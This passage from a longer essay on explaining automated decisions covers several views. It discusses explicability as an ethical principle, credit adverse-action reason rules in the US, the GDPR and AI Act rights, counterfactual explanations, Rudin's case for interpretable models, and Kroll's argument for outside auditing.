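A deeper argument concerns power, and would hold even if the decision were correct and final. Lenders, employers and benefits offices can seriously disrupt people's lives. Elanor Taylor cites Seth Lazar, who argues that automated decisions intensify existing relations of power, and that those who authorise such power must be able to tell whether its holders are using it legitimately. A benefits office that tells a claimant only that the computer rejected her gives her no reasons to dispute. Requiring the office to explain its decisions also requires it to have reasons for them.

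### Explicability as a fifth ethical principle

Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) gave this view its best-known ethical form in *AI4People*, a 12-expert committee's report on how to build a good society with AI. They compared 47 principles from six earlier documents with four that medical ethicists have used since the 1970s: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (people's power to make their own decisions) and justice (how benefits and burdens are shared). The committee thought the four fitted AI surprisingly well but were incomplete, so it added a fifth, explicability.

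The committee used the word broadly, to cover both intelligibility and accountability. Floridi and Cowls put this as two questions in 2019: "how does it work?" and "who is responsible for the way it works?" The second can be hard to answer. Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* (2026) describes an Italian woman who asked for a BancoPosta loan through a portal, although the lender was Deutsche Bank. Someone in her position has to find out who decided and who holds the file before she can contest the decision.

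Floridi and his co-authors treated explicability as a support for the other principles. A bank can't show that it treats applicants justly, and a hospital can't show that its software does more good than harm, if nobody knows how the system reaches its outputs or who is accountable for it. But Frank Ursin and colleagues, writing about radiology, argue that the original four principles are sufficient without it. Respect for autonomy requires doctors to explain things to patients before they consent, the duty to avoid harm requires doctors to oversee their tools, and justice requires that patients can appeal. João Cortese and colleagues add that if explicability matters only in combination with other principles, it isn't a principle itself.

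Defenders reply that the critics expect too much of a principle. In the early versions of medical ethics, the four principles were a middle layer between moral theories, which philosophers will never agree on, and practical rules. A principle qualified if people with different theories could accept it and it helped them decide what to do. Explicability plausibly passes that test. Whether it is called a principle matters little to a policymaker, because both sides accept that explanations serve other ends, so something else might serve those ends better in a particular application.

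### What counts as a reason in American credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act turned much of this argument into law decades ago. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets out what counts as a specific reason.

Each reason must name a factor that the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. If the age of an applicant's car counted against her, the letter must give "age of automobile" as a reason, even if she can't see why it matters. If one fact triggers automatic refusal, such as a bankruptcy, the letter must name it. If overdue debts on her credit report led to the refusal, the letter must mention the debts. Telling her that the lender used a credit report, or listing what lowered her credit score, isn't enough.

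The rules are looser about how a lender picks the principal reasons. The commentary suggests two methods. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. These can give different answers, so two lenders with identical models could lawfully send the same applicant different letters. The applicant in the logistic model described earlier has three missed payments and a debt ratio of 0.6. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 50%. If applicants as a whole resemble the typical customer in that example, with two missed payments and a debt ratio of 0.1, comparing her with them makes debt the main reason. If those who only just passed average two missed payments and a debt ratio of 0.65, comparing her with them makes missed payments the only reason, because her debt ratio is slightly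 lower than theirs.

The CFPB doesn't explain in the commentary why more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It probably thinks that each further reason matters less than the one before, and that a long list, such as all eight factors on Winnie Taylor's scorecard, makes it harder to see which reasons are worth acting on. A separate law on credit reports has a similar limit, requiring disclosure of up to four key factors behind a credit score, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the person.

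The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) addresses lenders whose models are so complex that they can't identify the reasons for a refusal. The duty to give reasons is the same whatever the technology, so a lender may not use a complex model if that means it can't give specific and accurate reasons. Failing to understand its own model is no defence, and it may not simply tick the nearest reason on the sample form. A footnote describes post hoc explanations as approximations and says that lenders who rely on them must be able to check that they are accurate. The bureau warns that this may be impossible with less interpretable models, so the circular comes close to banning lenders from using large neural networks.

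The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025) that covered 67 documents, including a 2023 circular on the sample forms. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but doesn't appear to have reissued the circular since. According to NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the bureau didn't question the content of any of the documents in the notice. That claim is slightly too strong, since the bureau complained that much of its guidance went beyond the statutes, although it didn't say that this circular did.

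The withdrawn circular only interpreted the Act and its regulation, and both still require specific reasons, with no exception for complex models. But lenders no longer have a clear official statement on the point, and the bureau also announced that it was reducing its enforcement to what statutes strictly require.

### The European right and the €10 phone contract

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) says that in practice this means a decision without meaningful human involvement, and links an €825 million fine on Uber to the article. Companies can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary or the person explicitly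 consents, but they must then let the person request human intervention, give their view and contest the result. National or EU law can authorise other automated decisions, with safeguards. Article 15 entitles people subject to these decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Neither article contains the word "explanation", which appears only in the GDPR's non-binding preamble. Scholars argued for years about whether the regulation gave anyone a right to an explanation.

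The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of that argument in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court had already ruled that the agency broke the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information, or at least a proper explanation of why it couldn't. The court that was asked to enforce that ruling didn't know what the agency had to hand over.

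In 2023, in a case about Schufa, the Court had already held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. The agency was therefore answerable, even though the phone company had turned her away.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, according to a passage of the judgment quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The Court also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. An American letter that gave "length of residence" as a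 reason would probably not meet the Court's requirements, because it identifies the data without explaining how the lender used them.

A company can no longer refuse to explain a decision simply because it believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets. It must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A national law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

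The ruling is much easier to apply to a logistic model than to a neural network. If nobody can state the principles a network applies, the company will have to offer a post hoc account, which may not describe the principles the network actually applied.

### Explanations that describe a different outcome

The Court's suggestion resembles a proposal that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell made in an influential article on the GDPR. They argued that companies could give people useful counterfactual explanations without revealing how the model works. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time.

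The logistic lender can calculate one in a line. With two missed payments instead of three, the applicant's log-odds would be

−3 + 0.8 × 2 + 2 × 0.6 = −0.2

which gives a probability of default of about 45%. That is below the limit of 50%, so the lender would have granted the loan. If one of the three missed payments is really the bank's mistake, she now knows that the mistake cost her the loan and that correcting it would be enough.

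If all three missed payments are genuine, she can't undo one, so the useful counterfactual is about her debt. With three missed payments, her risk falls to exactly 50% at a debt ratio of 0.3. On an annual income of €40,000, that means reducing her debts from €24,000 to €12,000.

For a more complicated model, Wachter and colleagues have a program search for the closest set of inputs that would produce the desired result. If x is the applicant's real record, x′ an altered one, f(x′) the model's output for the altered record, and y′ the output she wants, the program minimises

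λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and the program increases λ until the output is close enough. The second term measures how far the altered record is from the real one. To compare missed payments with debt ratios, the program divides the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people. Suppose this typical variation is 1 for missed payments and 0.2 for debt ratios. Removing one missed payment is then a distance of 1 ÷ 1 = 1, and lowering the debt ratio by 0.3 is a distance of 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5. The program would report removing the missed payment as the closest change, although the applicant can't do that unless it was recorded in error. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several counterfactuals.

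Counterfactuals therefore suit the aims of contesting errors and changing course, and they reveal little of the lender's method. But someone has to choose which counterfactuals to send, and the lender has an interest in that choice. Counterfactuals also describe the model as it was on the day of the decision, so an applicant who spends two years paying off €12,000 may find that the lender has replaced the model.

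### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR rules on automated decisions don't help much when a loan officer considers a score before refusing a loan. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers this case, because it applies to decisions made "on the basis of" an AI system's output, whether or not a person makes them.

The AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must provide the explanation, so a loan applicant would ask the bank, not the software company. The right applies to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, except critical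 infrastructure. These include credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so for fully automated credit decisions the GDPR will usually apply instead.

The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. The Act as a whole began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the July amendment did not change this general date. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed only certain provisions, including the main rules for Annex III systems, which now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 was not postponed, so formally it is already in force.

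It probably can't help anyone yet, though. The rule that classifies systems as high-risk is itself postponed. A claimant could argue that Annex III already lists the systems and that this is enough, but she would then run into the amended Article 111. It exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly from that date on. That covers every system in use today. Leaving aside the EU's large shared IT systems, which have their own deadline, the text seems to work out like this:

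| Type of system | When Article 86 takes effect |
|---|---|
| Annex III system first sold or used on or after 2 December 2027 | From its first use |
| Annex III system already on the market by then, with no significant design change | Not at all, unless it is intended for public authorities |
| Annex III system already on the market by then, with a significant design change later | From the change |
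| Annex III system already on the market by then and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Critical infrastructure, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Never |

The amendment's preamble extends the exemption to every unit of the same type and model, so a bank could buy a credit-scoring system in 2029 and owe no explanations under Article 86 because another bank was using the same one in 2026. Lenders often retrain their models on new data, so how far the exemption reaches may depend on whether courts treat retraining as a significant change in design.

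### Whether people explain themselves any better

John Zerilli and colleagues objected in 2019 that this approach holds machines to a standard that people don't meet. People making decisions rely on intuition, personal impressions and hunches they can't put into words. Psychologists have found that the reasons people give for their actions often differ from the actual causes. Alex London made a similar point about medicine, where doctors routinely make decisions they can't fully explain. If opaque decisions were unacceptable, much of ordinary medicine would be too, and few people believe that.

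Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh accept the double standard, arguing that automated systems should be more transparent than people. Others deny that people and automated systems are equally opaque. Uwe Peters argued in 2022 that experts absorb the norms of their profession as they train, and that these norms can be the real reasons for a decision even when the expert can't state them. Defenders of explicability have built on this, arguing that an investigator can find out why a hospital's doctors tend to admit one kind of patient and send another home by studying the hospital's training, guidelines and habits. People also choose an AI model's inputs and thresholds, but nothing reliably ties the patterns it learns to norms that anyone has thought about.

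This is a fair reply to the claim that people and machines are equally opaque, but it's awkward for defenders of an individual right, because it supports scrutiny of institutions instead. A study of a bank's culture could explain why its loan officers tend to distrust the self-employed without telling one self-employed applicant why she in particular was refused a loan.

American credit law suggests a simpler answer, which is to hold human and automated decisions to the same rule. Under the commentary on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders who rely on human judgement must also give reasons based on the factors that the decision-maker actually reviewed. A scorecard's reasons are easier to check, because an examiner can rerun it in seconds with one missed payment fewer, which nobody can do with a loan officer. It seems reasonable to expect more accurate reasons from a system that allows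 such checks, and Zerilli's objection doesn't count against that.

### Whether the explanations exist to be given

Elanor Taylor accepts most of the case for explanations but doubts that it establishes a right to them. A right to something burdens whoever has to provide it, so the benefits have to justify that burden. They can't do so if the right kind of explanation is impossible to produce.

She sets two conditions for an adequate explanation. It must identify difference-makers, the factors without which the decision would have gone the other way. It must also suit its purpose, whether that is judging fairness, protecting the person's control over her life or assessing harm to society. Her central claim is that the arguments for explanation often require information, including information about reasons, that is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. She would rather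 judge such systems by their outcomes.

How serious this is depends on the model. For the logistic lender, one line of arithmetic identifies the difference-makers. A program can sometimes find them for a neural network too, by searching for counterfactuals, which means submitting altered inputs and reading the outputs. But the answers may be useless. For a network that classifies photographs, the smallest change that flips the output is often a change to scattered pixels that is too faint for anyone to see. Those pixels did make the difference, but no patient or applicant could use that information.

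Her challenge is stronger for reasons in the sense of justifications. A lender could give perfect counterfactuals for the scorecard that gave newcomers more points than people who had lived at the same address for five years, without showing that it was right to use that pattern. A counterfactual may satisfy an applicant who wants to contest an error or improve her chances. But an applicant who wants the lender to justify its treatment of her needs an account from the people who chose the model, because the model doesn't contain one. That is a reason to put the duty on people, as Article 86 does, but it doesn't show that every automated decision comes with a reason that someone could extract.

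### Fair letters from an unfair lender

Joshua Kroll and other critics argue that an individual right to an explanation does nothing about unfairness between groups. Elanor Taylor gives the example of a lender that requires a higher salary from one candidate than from another for the same loan. Suppose the lender writes to one rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with a monthly income of €3,400, and to another that she would have got it with €3,000. Both letters are true, specific and useful, but neither applicant can tell that anything is wrong unless she sees the other's letter. Even then, the gap might have an innocent cause, such as different debts. Finding out whether the lender does this to a whole group requires hundreds of cases or access to the model.

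Supporters of the American rule wanted it to prevent discrimination as well as inform individual applicants. According to the CFPB's 2022 circular, the courts and Congress expected lenders to be less inclined to discriminate if they had to explain their refusals. That is plausible when a loan officer would have to write down a bad reason, but less so when a model disadvantages a group through harmless-looking inputs, because the lender may not know it is happening and every reason it sends out will look acceptable.

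## The view that high-stakes decisions need models people can understand

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use inherently interpretable (or "readable") models for serious decisions. She rejects the alternative of using a model that nobody understands and a second method to explain its decisions, as a lender could do when it must give every refused applicant a reason.

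### Why an explanation of an opaque model is sometimes wrong

According to Rudin, a post hoc explanation is usually a simpler model that imitates a complicated one. If the imitation matched the original in every case, a lender, for example, could discard the original. So if the lender still needs the original, the two must disagree in some cases, and in those cases the explanation is wrong. If they agree 90% of the time, one applicant in ten gets a wrong explanation, and no applicant can tell whether hers is wrong. Rudin concludes that people can't trust the explanations or the model behind them.

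Even an imitation that matches the original model's outputs may calculate them differently. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation can use race to reproduce scores that the original calculated without it.

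An explanation can also be accurate but give too little detail to be useful. Rudin shows two heat maps of the pixels that influenced an image network's classification of a photograph of a dog. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map of the evidence for "transverse flute".

Other problems arise when people use the score. COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and a judge who can't see the calculation may not know that they still have to consider it. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file.

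The argument works well against explanations that imitate a model, but it doesn't apply to counterfactuals. They come from the lender's own model, so "you would have got the loan with debts of €12,000" can be exactly true however complicated the model is. Rudin's main complaint about counterfactuals is that the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest for the applicant, and the lender rarely knows which change would be. The same problem applies equally to counterfactuals from a scorecard, although an applicant who has the scorecard can work out alternatives for herself.

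Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring challenge the assumption that an explanation has to be exact to be worth having. In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025; published as *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*), they argue that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand what a system does, make more accurate decisions with it, and justify those decisions.

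Rudin makes two policy proposals, both milder than the title of her paper. The first would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. The second, weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task, which would at least force them to try readable models.

In *Explainable AI Policy*, a paper for the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) urge policymakers to set clear "no-go" zones for post hoc explanations, depending on the use and its likely impact. They have little concern about an opaque model that chooses advertisements, but in policing, finance and health care they would accept post hoc explanations only as a last resort, if at all. They complain that most policies call for "explainability" without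 specifying whether post hoc explanations are enough, which leaves developers to decide.

All three authors work for PolyML, an AI company, and the paper promotes a technique called Fiins, which picks out a few important inputs before anyone builds the model. They say this makes it possible to build an interpretable model every time, whatever algorithm the developer uses. That seems too strong, because knowing which five inputs go into a neural network doesn't tell anyone how the network combines them.

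### The asthma rule

The best-known case for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the project.

The researchers compared several kinds of model by their AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset, the neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77.

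One of the less accurate models, a program that learned if-then rules, found that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the researchers showed this rule to the project's doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. The doctors considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia patients that hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. That treatment worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that asthmatics also tend to seek help sooner.

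The rule described the past correctly, but using it to decide whom to send home could have killed people, because it would have denied asthmatics the care that had kept them alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and the usual test would not have revealed it. Developers test a model on past patients whose records they left out of training, and hospitals had rushed the asthmatics among them to intensive care too. A model that rated asthmatics as low-risk would therefore have scored better on the test.

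The team knew of several ways to correct a neural network's handling of asthma, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they couldn't find out what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care, and the network would then recommend sending them home too. The team therefore chose logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy. The regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

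An examiner could have found the asthma pattern even in an opaque model by switching "asthma" from yes to no and seeing how the score changed. But she would have had to think of asthma first, whereas a readable model also shows her patterns she would never have thought to test.

The warning came from a model the team never used. That suggests a less demanding requirement than Rudin's: training a readable model on the same data and having experts review it, even if the hospital then uses a different model. This would catch faults in the data, but not faults found only in the opaque model.

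Two decades later, Caruana and his co-authors returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They used a generalised additive model with ten added pairs of inputs, which they could show as 56 charts. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two similar ones that the original project had missed, for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The heart rate chart had an odd flat stretch because nobody in the data had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently treated rates in that range as normal and entered zero.

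### Whether readable models are less accurate

The pneumonia team gave up accuracy for safety. If understandable models were always less accurate, hospitals that followed Rudin's proposal would have to accept more wrong predictions in return for a model they could understand. Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful facts, such as age, income and number of missed payments.

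One of her examples is a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

A program called CORELS produced the list by searching for the one that minimises

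share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS relies on mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them, and it found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

Matching COMPAS doesn't show that three rules can match the best machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin herself says that COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it. The other studies she cites are more relevant, since they compared readable models with standard machine-learning tools and found roughly equal accuracy across many definitions of reoffending.

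In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead submitted an additive model that people could read, and won the FICO Recognition Prize. She reports no difference in performance between the readable and the opaque entries. Rudin also helped to develop CORELS, so both examples come from someone with a stake in the result.

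She has a theory about why accurate, readable models should be common. A limited amount of data can't single out one best model, so many datasets have a large set of models that are almost equally accurate but make different predictions. She calls this the Rashomon set, and thinks that if it is large and varied enough, it probably contains a simple model. Her argument is about probability, so it doesn't prove that a simple model exists for any given dataset. Many complicated models can perform equally well when no simple one does, which seems to happen when the data are photographs.

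Two models that each misclassify 200 of 1,000 applicants can disagree about as many as 400 of them, so a lender's choice between equally accurate models may decide who gets a loan. Rudin sees this freedom to choose as an advantage, because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. But applicants may object if the chosen model refuses them a loan that the other would have approved.

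The results of recent comparisons are more mixed than either side suggests. The table shows AUC for four prediction tasks. "Additive model" here means one that also includes terms for some pairs of inputs.

| Task | Logistic regression | Additive model | Best opaque model tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.8432 | 0.8576 | 0.8493 | Caruana and colleagues |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.7523 | 0.7833 | 0.7835 | Caruana and colleagues |
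| Past heart attack | 0.8405 | 0.8430 | 0.8440 | Bin Tareaf and colleagues |
| Loan default, at a 15% default rate | 0.716 | not tested | 0.783 | Baesens and colleagues |

The pneumonia row leaves out the neural networks of the 1990s. They outperformed logistic regression on that dataset by about 0.02, so the additive model may still have performed slightly worse than they did.

The heart-attack figures come from *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten models on 442,067 responses to an American health survey. Given 10,000 pairs of people, one with a past heart attack and one without, the additive model would rank 8,430 correctly (an AUC of 0.843) and the best opaque model 8,440 (0.844). The choice of inputs mattered far more. Earlier studies had typically reported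 an AUC of about 0.89, but their inputs included facts that often follow from a diagnosis of heart disease, such as a chest scan. Removing two of those facts lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, roughly ten times the gap between the best and worst of the ten models.

The same study tested whether a readable model is easier to make fair. At a single cut-off, the additive model detected 75.4% of the women and 89.0% of the men who had had heart attacks. Editing its charts and baselines cut the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to 1.0. Using different cut-offs for women and men worked about as well, including for an opaque model. The charts did, however, show how sex affected the score through its interactions with age, general health and smoking.

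Rudin's case is harder to make for credit risk. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. TabPFN-3 did best, averaging 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost, the best of the tree ensembles. TabPFN-3 is a large neural network already trained on huge numbers of artificial tables, and it needs no further training for a new one. In a side experiment on six of the datasets, logistic regression trailed TabPFN-3 by 0.067 when 15% of borrowers defaulted. When only 0.25% defaulted, the gap shrank to 0.029, and logistic regression narrowly beat CatBoost.

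AUC measures only how well a model ranks people. TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was off by 0.08. A lender that only needs to rank applicants may not care, but a bank that uses the model to estimate its losses would have to correct the predictions first. The study also didn't test an additive model, so it can't show whether lenders have to choose between accuracy and readability or just need a readable model that is more accurate than logistic regression.

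How well a readable model performs can depend heavily on its type. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using the F1 score, which is high when a model finds most members of each class with few false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression, a readable model, scored 0.701 and XGBoost, a popular tree ensemble, scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost scored 0.974, but a decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.932.

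A regulator also can't simply name the best type of readable model. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Additive models were among the best at predicting quantities, but for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower will default, the ranking changed from one dataset to the next. The study didn't include opaque models, so for that comparison Billa and colleagues cite an earlier version of *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* by Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), which they consider strong evidence against the supposed trade-off.

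On tables of meaningful facts, a good readable model often, but not always, scores within a hundredth of the best opaque one, and plain logistic regression can score well below it. Rudin's first proposal depends on what counts as performing "equally well", so a regulator would have to set a margin. Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose 0.005 before they ran their tests, and their additive model passed. Someone would also have to check that the lender had tried hard enough to build a good readable model, because a company that wants to keep its opaque model could compare it with a badly built scorecard and report a large gap.

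Rudin thinks companies have reasons to avoid readable models. A company can't easily charge for each prediction when its whole model is three rules that anyone can copy. Readable models can also take more work to build. One of her collaborators spent months trying to make a medical scorecard by hand, and Billa's team found that methods that search for very compact models take much longer to train.

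The extra work of making a model understandable can improve its predictions. Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records dating back to the 1890s. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, but because the team could interpret the results, they found mistakes in the data, and correcting those improved the predictions significantly.

### Photographs, speech and text

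None of this evidence applies to photographs, recordings or free text, where no rule list or scorecard performs nearly as well as a neural network. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition.

Rudin's answer is to build neural networks whose workings people can follow. She and her colleagues designed one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs. It might match the head to one clay-coloured sparrow's and the throat to another's, then add up the similarities to identify the species. The network calculates its answer from these comparisons, so they are not an explanation made up afterwards. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on.

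This is an improvement on a heat map, but it makes only the last step readable. The earlier layers still determine whether two throats are alike, and the user can't see whether the match is based on colour, texture or lighting.

### Readable rules, unreadable inputs

Tables can have the same weakness. A five-line scorecard is not much use to an applicant if one line is "score from another company's model: 12 points". In a less obvious example, Baesens and colleagues compressed any dataset with more than 99 inputs into at most 99 "principal components", each a weighted mixture of the original inputs. Anyone can read the weights in a logistic model built on these components, but a loan officer can learn nothing from a weight on component 17. This is consistent with Rudin's claims, which she limits to data with meaningful features, but it means that a rule requiring readable models has to cover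 the inputs as well.

Size is another difficulty. Witzel and colleagues say that readable models stop being understandable at real-world sizes, and that nobody can grasp even a simple weighted sum with 50 or 100 terms. Caruana's team built a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms. They call it surprisingly intelligible because the software can show the doctor the most important terms for each patient first. Rudin similarly points out that a lender with hundreds of separate grounds for refusal needs to show an applicant only one that applies to her.

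Both are good answers for the individual patient or applicant, but they don't help someone who is looking for other rules like the asthma one. The pneumonia researchers could look for such rules because they had only 56 charts to check.

People may also trust a readable model too much. The pneumonia model's chart for age shows a small jump in risk at 67, and Caruana's team suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity or health insurance. This is plausible, but they warn that the jump could equally be due to chance or some other factor. Adding or removing an input could also change the chart. The doctors questioned the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. They might not have questioned a false pattern that matched their expectations, and the neat chart might even have made it more convincing.

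Using an opaque model doesn't solve this problem, because it can contain the same false patterns where nobody can see them. The sensible precaution is to tell users that a chart describes the model and not the causes of disease.

### Language models under a readable-only rule

A strict rule that allowed only readable models, such as scorecards, in lending, medicine and the courts would also keep out language models, even for tasks that no readable model can do, such as reading a payslip, summarising a patient's notes or translating a defendant's letter. Rudin's first proposal avoids this problem because it bans an opaque model only where an equally good readable one exists. Witzel and colleagues leave generative AI out of their paper, so it is unclear how their no-go zones would apply to it.

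For many decisions, a lender or hospital could divide the work between a language model and a scorecard. A lender's language model could read the payslips and fill in the applicant's income, and the scorecard could then make the decision. The language model would still be opaque, but a clerk could check the income against the payslips in seconds. If the language model instead rated the applicant's "reliability" out of ten, the clerk would have nothing to check the rating against, and reading the scorecard would no longer be enough to understand the decision.

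Some decisions can't be divided like this because they depend on interpreting text. A nurse who decides from a rambling message how urgently to see a patient has no short list of facts to put into a scorecard. If a hospital wants a language model to do that job, it has no readable model to prefer under Rudin's test, so it has to decide on other grounds whether the language model is good enough.

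## The view that outsiders must be able to scrutinise the system

A hospital that wants a language model to sort patients' messages may not have the option of using a model whose workings people can understand, but it can still let outsiders examine the one it chooses. They could run old messages through the model, count how often it treated a serious one as minor, and ask why the hospital thought the model was good enough. Supporters of this approach think such checks protect people better than individual explanations do. For example, a lender could give every applicant a true explanation and still treat a whole group unfairly.

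### Whether any system is beyond understanding

An outsider can examine why somebody built an AI system, how they chose the data and the measure of success, and why they decided it worked well enough to use, all without following the system's calculations. People who call neural networks incomprehensible often conclude that courts and lenders shouldn't use them, but Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, calls this a category error.

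Kroll borrows two terms from logic. An intensional definition of a collection gives a rule for what belongs in it, and an extensional definition lists its members. Intensional understanding of a system comes from its design, including who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why. Extensional understanding comes from measuring what goes in, what comes out and what happens to people afterwards. A lender's design records might show that managers asked only for fewer defaults, and that nobody asked which groups would be refused loans. A year of decisions would reveal those groups.

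On this view, inscrutability is a choice made by whoever runs the system. Aircraft software is also very complex, but its makers still offer robust guarantees of safety. Engineers in such fields present a system with an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended. Some companies instead apply machine learning to whatever data they have, without considering what the results should capture, which Kroll calls malpractice.

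Outsiders can learn a lot from a system's outcomes even when its owner keeps the design secret. Kroll's example is ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, which found that the score wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. This can happen even if a rating corresponds to the same re-arrest rate in both groups. Suppose a tool rates 500 of the 1,000 defendants in group A as high-risk, and 300 of the 1,000 in group B. In both groups, police later re-arrest 60% of the people rated high-risk and 20% of those rated low-risk. In group A, 600 people are not re-arrested, and 200 of them, or a third, had been rated high-risk. In group B, the figure is 120 out of 680, or 18%.

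The gap arises because the groups have different arrest rates, 40% and 32%. An examiner would need only the ratings and the later arrests to find the gap. She couldn't find it by reading the formula alone, and no letter to an individual defendant would mention it.

The pneumonia project is a hard case for Kroll, because its neural networks had a clear purpose and did well in tests despite the asthma problem. Kroll could fairly reply that the method includes checking what data really measure, so reviewers following it properly would have asked whether the records reflected the danger of the illness or the quality of the treatment. But one of them would still have had to think of that question.

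The argument is even harder to apply to language models. Their providers don't build them for a specific use, and a hospital that picks one to sort messages may know almost nothing about its design. It is still reasonable to expect the hospital to explain why it thinks the model is fit for the job, but it will have to rely almost entirely on tests.

### What examiners work with

An examiner usually starts with documents that describe what the system is for, which data the developers used, how they tested it and which faults they know about. Sometimes these documents are enough to find a problem. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its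 sample size, framing and coarse questions.

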